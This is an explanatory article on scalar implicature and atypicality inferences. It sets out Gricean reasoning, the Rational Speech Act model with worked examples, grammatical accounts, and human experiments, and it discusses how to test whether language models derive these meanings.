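# Scalar implicature and atypicality inferences in language models: do models derive meaning from informativeness?

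## Two inferences from how much a speaker says

Scalar implicature and atypicality inference are two kinds of conclusion that hearers draw from how much information a speaker gives. If a teacher says "Some of the students passed", people commonly draw the scalar implicature that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. If someone says "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!", hearers tend to draw the atypicality inference that Mary does not usually eat when she goes to a restaurant, although the speaker said only that she did this time. Hearers draw both conclusions because they expect speakers to say as much as the hearer needs and no more.

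Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who routinely draw such conclusions. When a model answers that not all the students passed, its answer could rest on something like the same expectation about informative speech, or only on the fact that "some" and "not all" often appear together in English text. Both explanations predict the same answer to the simple question, so researchers have had to design experiments in which the predictions differ.

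### Saying and implicating

A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. "All of the students passed" entails "Some of the students passed" (provided there were any students). "Some of the students passed" does not entail that any of them failed, so a hearer who concludes that some failed must be drawing on something other than the literal meaning of the words.

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) introduced the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. B has not said that the friend is dishonest, but A can work out that B thinks he might be, because otherwise the remark about prison would have no point.

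Grice's explanation was that people treat conversation as a joint effort and expect one another to contribute what its purpose calls for. He divided this expectation into maxims under four headings: quantity, quality (say what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). The first half of the quantity maxim is that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and the second is that they should not be more informative than that. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

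The teacher who says only "some" says less than expected, and the person who mentions that Mary ate says more. Grice was much surer of the rule against saying too little than of the rule against saying too much. Atypicality inferences depend on the second rule, which was the part of his theory he trusted least. He called it "disputable" because an over-informative speaker may be wasting time without being uncooperative, and he suspected that the requirement to be relevant would have the same effect. He did give one example in which saying too much conveys something. A asks whether a thing is so, and B replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such. If A thinks the extra assurance is deliberate, A may infer that the matter is controversial.

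### From "some" to "not all"

The reasoning behind scalar implicature is older than Grice. In *Quantity Implicatures*, Geurts quotes an 1865 passage in which John Stuart Mill considers the remark "I saw some of your children to-day". Mill wrote that the hearer may infer that the speaker did not see them all, "not because the words mean it", but because a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so. He added that the speaker must have known whether those were all the children, a condition that matters a good deal for the experiments on language models.

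Linguists have since called the stronger sentence an alternative, meaning something the speaker could have said instead. For words like "some", they take the alternative from a scale. Van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, defines a lexical scale as a set of expressions that are ordered by entailment, belong to the same part of speech and domain of meaning, and are about equally complex. "Some" and "all" form such a scale, as do "likely" and "certain". The hearer then reasons about the students as follows.

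1. The teacher said that some of the students passed.
2. The teacher could have said that all of them passed. That sentence is no longer or harder to say, and it is more informative, because it is true in fewer situations.
3. The difference is relevant to the conversation, so a cooperative teacher who believed the stronger sentence would have used it.
4. The teacher therefore does not believe that all of the students passed.
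5. The teacher is in a position to know. So the teacher believes that not all of them passed, and a hearer who trusts the teacher will believe it too.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because a teacher who does not believe that everyone passed may not know whether everyone did. If the teacher has marked only half of the papers, the hearer should stop at step 4 and conclude that the teacher does not know about the rest, which linguists call an ignorance inference. Step 3 can also fail. If the only question was whether the school would have anyone to enter for the next round, "some" is a complete answer and the hearer has little reason to wonder about "all".

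The speaker can withdraw the conclusion because it depends on assumptions about the speaker. "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did" is consistent, whereas "Some of the students passed; in fact, none of them did" is a contradiction. This withdrawal is called cancellation, and Grice took it to be a mark of conversational implicature in general. Van Tiel warns against relying on it too heavily, since some implicatures are hard to cancel and speakers can also cancel one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

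Negation provides another check because it reverses the order of strength. "It is not likely to rain" is a stronger statement than "It is not certain to rain", so a speaker who chooses the weaker one may suggest that rain is likely. A hearer who had only learned to add "but not certain" to every "likely" would get these sentences wrong.

Some linguists hold a rival to Grice's account, in which the grammar of the sentence contains a silent operator that works roughly like "only", so that "some" can mean "only some" without any reasoning about the speaker. Van Tiel argues that Grice's account is still better supported, and notes that defenders of the silent operator also rely on Gricean reasoning to explain ignorance inferences. But if those defenders are right about ordinary cases, a person could infer "not all" with little use of informativeness, and a language model that did the same would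 be no less humanlike.

Geurts objects instead that the attention paid to scales has distorted the subject. If someone is asked who is coming to a meeting and answers "Albinoni, Boccherini, and Corelli", the hearer infers that nobody else is coming. The answer contains no word that could be swapped for a stronger one, so the hearer relies only on the assumption that the speaker would have named a fourth person if there were one.

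### From "she ate there" to "she does not usually eat"

Mary's case has no scale in it either. The inference depends on script knowledge, which is knowledge of how an everyday activity usually goes. A visit to a restaurant involves taking a table, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. People fill in these events so readily that, when they recall a story, they have trouble telling which events it mentioned and which they supplied. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, built their experiments on this knowledge. One of their stories includes the lines "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" The second sentence is informationally redundant, meaning that the hearer could already infer it from shared knowledge.

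In *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024) split the hearer's work into four steps, which apply to Mary as follows:

1. Notice the redundancy. People who go to restaurants eat there, so "She ate there!" adds nothing to what the hearer already assumed.
2. See that this breaks a norm. The speaker could have said nothing, which would have been cheaper and, on the face of it, just as informative.
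3. Infer atypicality. The remark would be worth making if Mary often went to restaurants without eating, so perhaps she does.
4. Fit this to the rest of what one knows. Perhaps she usually orders only a drink.

The last step is unusual because the hearer has to invent a circumstance. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked people to explain their answers, and many supplied a circumstance of this kind. In a story that introduces Mary as a journalist, one participant quoted by Kurch and colleagues supposed that she sometimes interviews people in restaurants.

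The hearer has in effect kept the assumption that the speaker is sensible and given up an assumption about the world. The hearer could instead conclude that the speaker is a bit strange, or is about to add something more interesting ("He paid the cashier. Then he noticed it was his classmate."). For this reason Kravtchenko and Demberg expected emphasis to matter, and they found that the inference was weaker when they removed the exclamation mark. The inference also requires that the activity be possible without the event, so hearing that a tennis player used a racket won't lead anyone to conclude that the player usually plays without one.

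Kravtchenko and Demberg avoid the word "implicature" for this effect. An implicature is something the speaker means the hearer to understand. Their participants only overhear characters in a story talking to each other, so the experiments cannot establish what the speaker intended.

The conclusion about Mary also goes against the literal evidence. Someone who learns that a thing happened once has, if anything, a reason to think that it happens more often. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this upward revision a typicality inference and treats it as plain belief updating, with no reasoning about the speaker. For example, a reader told that Anahita thanked her boss and was in tears may well conclude that she cries more easily than most people. A reader told that Anahita thanked her boss and, guess what, she meant it may instead conclude that she usually does not. Someone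 who takes "She ate there!" at face value should leave their estimate of how often she eats there unchanged or raise it, so a lowered estimate is evidence that they did not take the sentence at face value.

### Why researchers test both

"Some" is one of the most common words in English, and "some but not all" is a stock phrase. Many textbooks and papers on meaning also discuss the inference from "some" to "not all". A language model could learn this inference as though it were part of the word's definition, and would then give the right answer most of the time without any expectations about speakers.

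No such shortcut exists for the Mary example. "Ate" does not mean "seldom eats", and the associations that a model could pick up from text favor the opposite inference, because restaurants and eating go together. A model that relied on links between words should do well on "some" and badly on the Mary example, whereas a model with a general expectation of informative speech should do well on both.

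A model might have the expectation and still fail on the Mary story because it lacks the script knowledge, or because nothing prompts it to treat the redundancy as a fault. People do not always draw the atypicality inference either, so a model has to be compared with what people actually do on the same stories. A success could also reflect memorization, since Kravtchenko and Demberg put all 24 of their stories online and a recent model may have been trained on them and on discussions of them.

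### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word) that could come next. Training consists of adjusting the model, over a vast body of text, so that the words that really came next get higher probabilities. Researchers often convert the probability into surprisal, its negative logarithm:

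surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

A model with only this training is a base model, and researchers usually study it through its probabilities. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and answer questions, so researchers can ask it how often Mary eats when she goes to restaurants. Linguists use the term "metalinguistic prompt" for a question that asks for an explicit judgement about a sentence. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers can also ask an ordinary instruction-tuned model to work step by step, and Chi and colleagues compared that method with direct questions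 and with surprisal.

Writers mostly leave out events that readers can fill in, as Kravtchenko and Demberg point out, so a model's training text already reflects the habit of being informative. A model could give "She ate there" a low probability after "Mary went to a restaurant" just because people seldom write it. That low probability would reflect the oddity of the remark without amounting to a conclusion about Mary.

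### Derived or associated

In terms of observable behavior, a model derives an inference if its answer changes when the grounds for the inference change, and merely associates if its answer depends on the wording instead.

Researchers can vary what the speaker knows. If they add that the teacher has marked only half the papers, the sentence still contains "some", but step 5 no longer follows. A model that simply associates "some" with "not all" should still answer "not all". Similarly, a stranger who knows nothing of Mary's habits can't be hinting that they are unusual.

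Kravtchenko and Demberg removed the redundancy in a second version of the shopping story, in which John is typically broke and doesn't usually pay. The remark "He paid the cashier!" has the same wording but is now informative, so the hearer doesn't need to find a reason for it. Estimates of how often John pays should be low before the remark, and the remark should not lower them further.

An experiment of this kind needs a prior-only control, which measures the same belief without showing the remark. A low estimate of how often John pays is evidence of an inference only if the estimate without the remark was higher. Kravtchenko and Demberg collected the two estimates for each story from different people, so that nobody's first answer could influence their second.

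Finally, one can keep the grounds for the inference fixed and change the wording. Chi and colleagues asked how likely an event was in general, and then asked about the same event for a named person in a short dialogue that did not mention the event. The two answers should roughly agree. However, not every effect of wording counts against a model. People respond to an exclamation mark, for example, presumably because it is evidence of what the speaker wanted to convey.

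None of these experiments shows directly what happens inside a model. A model that had learned enough associations could give the same answers as one that derives the meaning. For example, a model trained on many stories about half-marked papers might learn that "some" goes with "doesn't know yet" in such stories. Passing a test rules out the cruder associations, and passing each further variation rules out a few more. The model's own explanations are of limited help because, as Kurch and colleagues caution, the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

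The same gap exists for people. Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, and required only that the intuition be "replaceable by an argument". The numbered steps above are arguments of this kind, which would justify the conclusion, but a hearer who reaches it in a fraction of a second need not have gone through each step. Behavioural experiments can establish whether a model's answers vary as those arguments imply they should. Researchers would also have to examine the model's internal activity to find out how it arrives at its answers.

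## How the inferences can be derived, in theory

Grice's reasoning explains why a hearer infers "not all" from "some", but it does not specify how confident the hearer should be, or how far that confidence should drop if the teacher may not have marked every paper. Psychologists have since turned the reasoning into a calculation, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The listener in this model interprets an utterance by considering how likely an informative speaker would be to choose it in each situation the listener thinks possible.

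### The Rational Speech Act model

The model consists of three equations, in which s is a state of the world and u is an utterance:

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one divides the values on the right by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The literal listener knows only what the words mean. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance u is true in state s and 0 if it is false, and P(s) is the probability of s before the utterance. The literal listener therefore rules out the states in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

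The speaker wants the literal listener to end up believing the truth. ln L₀(s | u) is the negative of the true state's surprisal for the literal listener after hearing the utterance, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when the utterance leaves no doubt about the state. C(u), the utterance's cost, is the effort of producing it. α (alpha) is the speaker's rationality. A speaker with an α of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always chooses the best utterance.

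The pragmatic listener represents an ordinary hearer, who uses this picture of the speaker to infer which state probably led to the utterance.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the idea on sets of three objects. If a set contains a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the word "blue" fits two objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With an α of 1 and equal starting odds, a listener who hears "blue" should therefore give the blue square a probability of 60%. In the experiment, some participants bet on which word a speaker would use and others bet on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the bets on words at 0.98 and with the bets on objects at 0.99. The correlation for objects fell to 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100, so these easy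 cases account for part of the near-perfect fit. Frank and Goodman held the cost term constant because they had roughly matched the words for complexity, but cost matters much more for the remark about Mary.

### "Some" in numbers

In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) applied the model to "some". The smallest version has two equally likely states, "some but not all passed" and "all passed", and two utterances, "some" and "all", with no penalty for using either. The arithmetic is short because exp(α × ln x) equals x^α.

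1. "Some" is true in both states, so it leaves the literal listener with a probability of 0.5 for each. "All" is true in only one state and leaves the literal listener certain.
2. If not everyone passed, "all" is false and the speaker says "some" with probability 1.
3. If everyone passed, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" has a weight of 0.5 to the power α. With α = 1, the speaker says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.
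4. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares 1 with 1/3, and gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

With α = 4, a speaker who knows that everyone passed says "some" with probability 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 0.06. The listener's belief in "not all" rises to 1 / 1.06, or about 0.94. The listener is never quite certain, because the speaker might have chosen a poor description.

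The calculation assumes that the teacher knows the results. A speaker who is unsure has to average over the states that might be true, so Goodman and Stuhlmüller replaced ln L₀(s | u) with its expected value given what the speaker has seen. Suppose the teacher has marked half the papers and found only passes. Someone may still have failed, which would make "all" false and L₀ equal to 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the teacher will not say "all". The teacher says "some" whether or not everyone passed, and the listener's belief in "not all" stays at 0.5. If the listener instead thinks there is an even chance that the teacher has marked everything, a teacher whose students all passed would say "some" with probability 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.53. The belief in "not all" is then 1 / 1.53, or about 0.65.

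Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this prediction with stories such as one about Laura, who receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain checks. She says how many letters she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided 100 dollars among the possible totals of letters with checks. They bet more on two than on three when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two. For the main comparison, Goodman and Stuhlmüller set aside answers where participants suspected that Laura knew the total anyway.

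Their experiment with number words is harder to explain with a simple rule that ignorance blocks the implicature. Laura looks at two of three letters and says that one has a check. She would have said "two" if both had checks, so the total cannot be three, but the unopened letter could bring it to two. Participants bet more on a total of one than on three, and did not bet reliably more on one than on two. With α set to 3.4 for both experiments, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96.

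### When the remark is odd

The exam example hides a weakness of the model because it starts with equal odds. Suppose instead that someone has thrown marbles into water, the listener is 95% sure that all of them sank, and a witness says "Some of the marbles sank". The literal listener would still be 95% sure that all of them sank after hearing "some", so "some" conveys that state almost as well as "all" does. With α = 4, a speaker who saw every marble sink would say "some" with probability 0.95⁴ / (0.95⁴ + 1), or about 0.45. The pragmatic listener's belief in "not all" therefore rises only from 5% to about 10%.

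Most people find that result wrong, because the remark strongly suggests that some marbles floated. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, confirmed this intuition with 90 such events, each involving fifteen objects. One group of participants estimated how many objects would sink, break or stick to a wall, and other groups gave estimates after a witness had spoken. When the witness said "some", participants thought it unlikely that all fifteen objects were affected, even for events that people expect to happen every time. When the remark did not mention the number, estimates closely followed the usual expectations, which shows that participants still knew how such objects normally behave.

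Degen and colleagues concluded that an odd remark leads listeners to doubt the background knowledge that they brought to it. Perhaps the marbles are hollow. They added a variable w, for "wonky", to the model. If the world is normal, the listener uses the usual expectations, and if it is wonky, the listener treats every number from none to fifteen as equally likely. The pragmatic listener infers both things at once:

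L₁(s, w | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, w) × P(s | w) × P(w)

In a normal world, an informative speaker would rarely say "Some of the marbles sank", so hearing it is evidence that the world is not normal. The change reduced the mean squared error for the estimated number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15.

Some of that improvement was to be expected, since Degen and colleagues fitted the new variable to the same answers. In the best fit, the listener also gave a wonky world a 50% chance before anyone had spoken, which seems high given that people kept their usual expectations after an uninformative remark. But the model also predicted how normal people would find the objects, a question that wasn't used in the fitting. For "some", it predicted that people would find the objects abnormal when the event was very unlikely, fairly normal when it was moderately likely, and abnormal again when it was almost certain.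 The answers of another 60 participants followed this lopsided U-shape.

The marbles example connects scalar implicature and atypicality inferences. "Some" has a stronger alternative, as in the exam example, but the listener also revises a belief about how things usually go, as in the story about Mary.

### Mary at the restaurant

The figures in this example are invented. Someone overhears the remark "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" The speaker and addressee know Mary's habits, but the overhearer does not. The overhearer believes there is an 85% chance that Mary is a habitual eater, who eats on 95% of her restaurant visits, and a 15% chance that she eats on only 50% of them. Before hearing the second sentence, the overhearer expects her to eat on 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 ≈ 88% of visits.

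Suppose first that nobody mentions that Mary ate, and the overhearer learns it another way, perhaps from a receipt. A habitual eater is more likely to have eaten, so the probability that Mary is one rises to 0.8075 / 0.8825 = 0.915. The overhearer then makes a typicality inference, raising the estimate of how often she eats to 0.915 × 0.95 + 0.085 × 0.50 = 91%.

A remark also carries information about why the speaker made it. The speaker could have stopped after "Mary went to a restaurant" instead of adding that she ate. If the addressee knows that Mary usually eats at restaurants, silence would leave them 95% sure that she ate, and the remark would add very little. If she eats only half the time, silence would leave them 50% sure. With α = 4, silence has a weight of 0.95⁴ = 0.815 in the first case and 0.50⁴ = 0.0625 in the second. The remark leaves the addressee certain in both cases, so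 its weight, exp(−4c), depends only on its cost c. This weight is 0.301 for a cost of 0.3 and 0.018 for a cost of 1.

| | Habitual eater | Eats half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability × chance that she ate | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 | 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.0750 |
| Chance of the remark at cost 0.3 | 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.815) = 0.270 | 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.0625) = 0.828 |
| Product of the two | 0.218 | 0.062 |
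| Probability after the remark | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Chance of the remark at cost 1 | 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.815) = 0.022 | 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0625) = 0.227 |
| Product with the first row | 0.0178 | 0.0170 |
| Probability after the remark | 0.511 | 0.489 |

At a cost of 0.3, the overhearer now expects Mary to eat on 85% of her visits (0.778 × 0.95 + 0.222 × 0.50). At a cost of 1, the estimate is 73% (0.511 × 0.95 + 0.489 × 0.50).

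Learning that Mary ate raises the overhearer's estimate from 88% to 91%, but the fact that someone bothered to mention it lowers the estimate. The net change depends on how much effort the overhearer thinks the remark took. If it took no effort, the estimate would be 89%, close to the original 88%. When the estimate barely changes, the overhearer may therefore have ignored the remark, or may have reasoned about it and found that the two effects nearly cancelled.

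The result also depends on assuming that the speaker is rational. If α is 0, the speaker makes the remark at random and the estimate returns to 91%. In the RSA model in He and Kaiser's *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, the listener can revise beliefs about shared knowledge, the speaker's rationality, or both. If listeners resolve the odd remark in different ways, their average estimate could hide large changes in individual estimates.

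### A published model of atypicality inferences

In a second 2022 paper, *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, Kravtchenko and Demberg built an RSA model for their own stories. They first showed why the basic version cannot produce the inference. In the shopping story, the basic listener infers only whether John paid. "He paid the cashier" settles this, but the listener learns nothing about how often he pays, because the sentence is equally compatible with every habit.

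Their remedy follows Degen and colleagues. The listener infers two things together, whether John paid this time and how often he usually pays, which they call habituality and write as h:

L₁(s, h | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, h) × P(s | h) × P(h)

Mary's example uses the same equation with only two possible habits. Kravtchenko and Demberg allowed every value of h from 0 to 1 and took the starting probabilities from ratings by participants who had read the stories without the redundant remark. With this change, the model produced the atypicality inference.

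It still failed to explain why an exclamation mark or an opening "Oh yeah" strengthens the inference. Kravtchenko and Demberg gave these emphatic versions higher costs, but this made virtually no difference to the listener's conclusion. In the equations, all three versions of the remark are equally informative because they are true in the same situations, and the extra cost makes a speaker choose an emphatic version less often by the same factor whatever John's habits are. The choice of version therefore carries no information about him. In the restaurant example, a higher cost did lower the estimate, but only because there was just one way of mentioning the meal. When a lower-cost version is also available, the listener can only conclude that the speaker took unnecessary trouble.

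Kravtchenko and Demberg solved this by assuming that listeners sometimes fail to notice or remember a remark. They set the chance of missing the plain version altogether at 1%, and the chance of missing an emphatic one at 0.01%. If John almost always pays, missing the remark does little harm, because the listener will assume he paid anyway. If he rarely pays, a listener who misses it will probably believe something false, so the speaker has reason to put more effort into being noticed. Emphasis is therefore evidence that the event was unusual, and the revised model reproduced the stronger inferences.

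The model matches people's ratings only qualitatively. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose values that seemed plausible for the costs and the chances of being missed, rather than estimating them from data, although they found that moderate changes made little difference. They also call the attention-based explanation a stipulation that needs testing. The model did not reproduce a cluster of ratings at the middle of the scale, which Kravtchenko and Demberg attribute to people choosing the midpoint when unsure. Liu and Demberg (2026) point out in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* that the model treats every listener as fully rational, so it cannot explain why only some people draw the inference.

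### Grammar in place of reasoning

Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar implicatures and their interface with grammar*, describes a long debate over whether principles of rational action can explain scalar implicature. The grammatical account relies instead on the silent operator that resembles "only", which linguists usually write as exh (for "exhaustive"). The operator is optional, so "Some of the students passed" has two possible structures, and only the one with exh adds that the stronger alternatives are false.

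Defenders of this account have a good objection to Gricean reasoning. In *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, Fox (2014) considers the simplest form of the quantity maxim, which requires speakers to give all the relevant information they have. Under this maxim, a teacher who knew whether all the students had passed should say either "all" or "some but not all", so a hearer who is told only "some" should conclude that the teacher doesn't know.

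The same difficulty appears in the exam example if "some but not all" is added to the available utterances at no cost. The speaker then has a precise description for each state and is equally unlikely to use the vague "some" in either, so the listener's belief in "not all" falls from 0.94 to 0.5. Giving the longer phrase a cost of 1 raises it to 0.93. The RSA model therefore derives the implicature only with suitable assumptions about which alternatives the speaker considers and their costs.

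Fox's main argument uses a game show. Five of 100 boxes contain a million dollars each. The host knows which ones, and everybody understands that the host will hold back some of this information when giving hints. The host says, "There is money in box 20 or 25." In ordinary conversation, listeners would conclude that the speaker is unsure which box it is, but nobody concludes this about the host. According to Fox, they may still conclude that the money is not in both boxes. If both turn out to contain money, a contestant can fairly complain that the hint was wrong, whereas the complaint would make no sense if the host had said "20 or 25 or both". Fox reports the same contrast between "some of the red boxes" and "some or all of the red boxes".

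If the inference to "not both" depended on expecting the host to be fully informative, it should disappear along with the inference that the host is unsure. The grammatical account allows it to remain, because exh does not depend on the host's cooperation. The evidence is Fox's own judgements and those of a few informants. Fox also discusses a possible Gricean reply, in which contestants interpret the hint as if an ordinary cooperative speaker had given it. The debate continues in *Gricean views of exhaustification* (Zumchak and Schwarz, 2026), which examines Westera's proposal that speakers should also draw attention to every relevant possibility. Under this proposal, contestants may rule out money in both boxes because the host did not draw attention to that possibility. Zumchak and Schwarz find a gap in this derivation and offer two repairs, but both depart from Grice's original explanation.

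The RSA model also has difficulty with phrases like "some or all". If "some" already means "some and possibly all", adding "or all" doesn't change the meaning. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, accept that the basic model cannot handle such cases. They extend it with a listener who is uncertain which precise meaning the speaker gives a word, so the model can combine reasoning about speakers with enriched word meanings.

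If the grammatical account is right, a plain "some" question is nearly useless as a test of reasoning about speakers. Stories about what the speaker knows are better tests, but they do not fully distinguish the two accounts, because exh is optional and a hearer can leave it out when it would make the speaker claim more than they could know. Goodman and Stuhlmüller acknowledge that the grammatical account could be amended this way, but argue that the amended account would need additional mechanisms to explain their results with number words.

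A system that never adjusts to the speaker's knowledge matches neither account of what people do. In *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, Trott gave the story about Laura's letters to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 answered that two of the three letters had checks, regardless of whether Laura had looked at one, two or three of them. Trott compares this to having "some but not all" as the stored meaning of "some". When Trott left out Laura's remark about "some" and asked whether she knew the total, GPT-3 answered correctly, so it could work out what she knew in this story but did not use that to interpret "some". The test used a single story and a model that is now very old, but it shows the value of asking about the speaker's knowledge separately.

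The grammatical account is much harder to apply to atypicality inferences because, as Ryzhova and Demberg (2023) note, they do not involve scales of words. The alternative to the remark about Mary is silence, so there is no stronger sentence for exh to negate. A system that concludes that Mary seldom eats in restaurants must have connected the remark to her habits in some other way.

### What a system that derives these meanings should do

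The models lead to the following predictions, which researchers can test without looking inside a system. The predictions are more about the direction of a change than its exact size, because the size depends on α and on costs that nobody has measured for most utterances.

1. The inference from "some" to "not all" should weaken as the speaker's knowledge decreases. The change should be gradual, and if Laura has looked at two letters and found one check, the system should rule out a total of three while leaving two open.

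2. The inference should depend on what the speaker could have said. If the rules of a game allow a speaker to say only "some" or "none", then "some" is the best description even when "all" would be true, and it should no longer suggest "not all".

3. "Some of the marbles sank" should still suggest that some did not, even though marbles normally sink. The same system should also become more inclined to think that there is something unusual about the marbles or the water.

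4. A redundant remark should lower the estimate of how often the event happens, compared with a prior-only control. Learning the same fact from a receipt should leave the estimate unchanged or raise it. A system that lowers its estimate in both cases is not responding to the speaker's choice to mention the event.

5. The estimate should not fall when the remark is informative, as in the version of the shopping story in which John is typically broke. The fall should also shrink or disappear if the speaker habitually states the obvious.

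6. An exclamation mark or "Oh yeah" should strengthen the atypicality inference. This prediction is less secure than the others, because it needs the added assumption about attention. A system that failed it could still be reasoning as the simpler RSA model does.

7. The system should follow the same norm when it speaks. The listener in the RSA model interprets utterances by means of a model of the speaker, and that model also predicts what to say. A system telling someone about a shopping trip should leave out that John paid if he always does, and mention it if he hardly ever does. Kravtchenko and Demberg's revised model further predicts that speakers will choose emphatic wording for the most surprising events, which they had not yet tested on people.

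## What people infer in experiments

Real listeners disagree with one another, unlike the ideal listener of the Rational Speech Act model. Given the same sentence, some people draw the inference and others do not, and the proportions change with the wording, the story and the experimenter's question. Whether a language model counts as humanlike therefore depends on which human results are used for comparison.

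### Rejecting a true sentence

Much of the experimental work on scalar implicature began with Noveck (2001), who reported in *When Children Are More Logical than Adults* that adults tended to call sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks" false, while children more often accepted them. These sentences are literally true but underinformative, because a speaker could truthfully have said "all". Psychologists have usually taken "false" as a sign that the person understood "some" as "some but not all". Later experimenters mostly used pictures instead of general knowledge, partly because a participant might have been thinking of baby giraffes.

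How often people reject underinformative sentences depends heavily on what they are asked. *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures* (Kissine and De Brabanter, 2023) compares earlier experiments and finds that people reject these sentences about 30–40% of the time when asked whether they are true, but 80–98% of the time when asked whether they are appropriate. Geurts and Pouscoulous found a similar gap within one group of people. When all the Bs in a picture were in the left-hand box, participants called "Some of the Bs are in the box on the left" false in 34% of cases. When asked directly whether the sentence implied that some of the Bs were elsewhere, they said yes in 62% of cases.

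A rejection would also be a strange implicature. Someone who can see that all the Bs are in the box has no reason to conclude that some are not, so Grice's reasoning should not lead them to "not all". Kissine and De Brabanter therefore asked whether people who reject such a sentence have "not all" in mind. Their participants saw twelve balls, green for successful shots and red for misses, and judged the sentence "The player scored with some balls". In the critical pictures, all twelve balls were green. Participants then chose whether "The player scored with some, maybe all the balls" or "The player scored with some, but not all the balls" was closer to the sentence they had judged.

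People almost always chose "some, maybe all", whether they had answered "true" or "false". Among those who had answered "false", the estimated probability of choosing "some, but not all" was about 0.1%. In a second experiment, the picture and the participant's own answer stayed on the screen, and participants completed the statement "You decided that the sentence above is FALSE because it means that ...". They still almost never chose "some, but not all". In a third experiment, participants judged whether the sentence was the right thing to say, and the probability of choosing "some, but not all" rose to about 30%, with a wide margin of error. Participants mostly chose "some, but not all" when some of the balls were red and the original sentence was straightforwardly true, so they did not simply dislike the phrase "but not all".

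Kissine and De Brabanter conclude that people can reject an underinformative sentence without inferring "not all". People know from experience that speakers do not say "some" when everyone can see that "all" is true, and this knowledge is enough to make the sentence seem wrong.

However, this choice does not explain why anyone would call the sentence false, since it was true of the picture if it meant "some, maybe all". Participants may have picked the paraphrase that fitted the picture instead of reporting how they had understood the sentence. Kissine and De Brabanter consider this explanation for their first experiment, and also allow that people might derive "not all" without being aware of it. Even on a cautious reading, though, a rejection is poor evidence that someone has drawn the inference.

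The same caution applies to any test that scores a language model by which sentences it rejects. A model that rejects "Some giraffes have long necks" may only have learned that people do not talk that way, and might still not conclude from "Some students passed" that some failed. A better test describes a situation in which the facts are not already known, and asks whether some students failed instead of whether the sentence is acceptable. A model that accepts an underinformative sentence as true can still be humanlike, because people accepted such sentences in most of their answers in the picture experiments.

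### Effort or default

Theorists also disagree about how hearers get from "some" to "not all". Levinson (2000), in *Presumptive Meanings*, held that hearers make the inference by default and withdraw it if the context counts against it. On rival accounts, such as relevance theory, hearers add "not all" to the literal meaning only when the context makes this worthwhile, and doing so takes effort.

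In *Some Utterances Are Underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) timed people's judgements of sentences like the one about giraffes. People took longer to answer "false" than "true". The default account suggests that "true" should take longer, because the hearer has to withdraw "not all" to reach the literal reading. If Kissine and De Brabanter are right, this result is much weaker evidence against the default account, since the extra time may not have gone into deriving "not all". Participants may have noticed at once that the sentence was odd and then needed a moment to decide whether an odd sentence is false.

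Eye movements can measure the inference without relying on people to reject a sentence. In *Online Interpretation of Scalar Quantifiers*, Huang and Snedeker (2009) showed participants scenes in which, for example, one girl had some of the socks and another had all of the soccer balls, and asked them to point to the girl with "some of the socks". Because "socks" and "soccer balls" start with the same sounds, only the implicature could pick out the right girl until the end of the last word. Participants were slower to look at her after "some" than to look at the other girl after "all". In *"Some," and Possibly All, Scalar Inferences Are Not Delayed*, Grodner and colleagues (2010) found no such delay in a similar experiment. One likely reason is that Huang and Snedeker also used instructions with "two" and "three", which describe small sets better than "some" does, while Grodner and colleagues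 left number words out. If so, the speed of the inference depends on which alternatives the hearer has in mind, and the inference is neither an automatic default nor always delayed.

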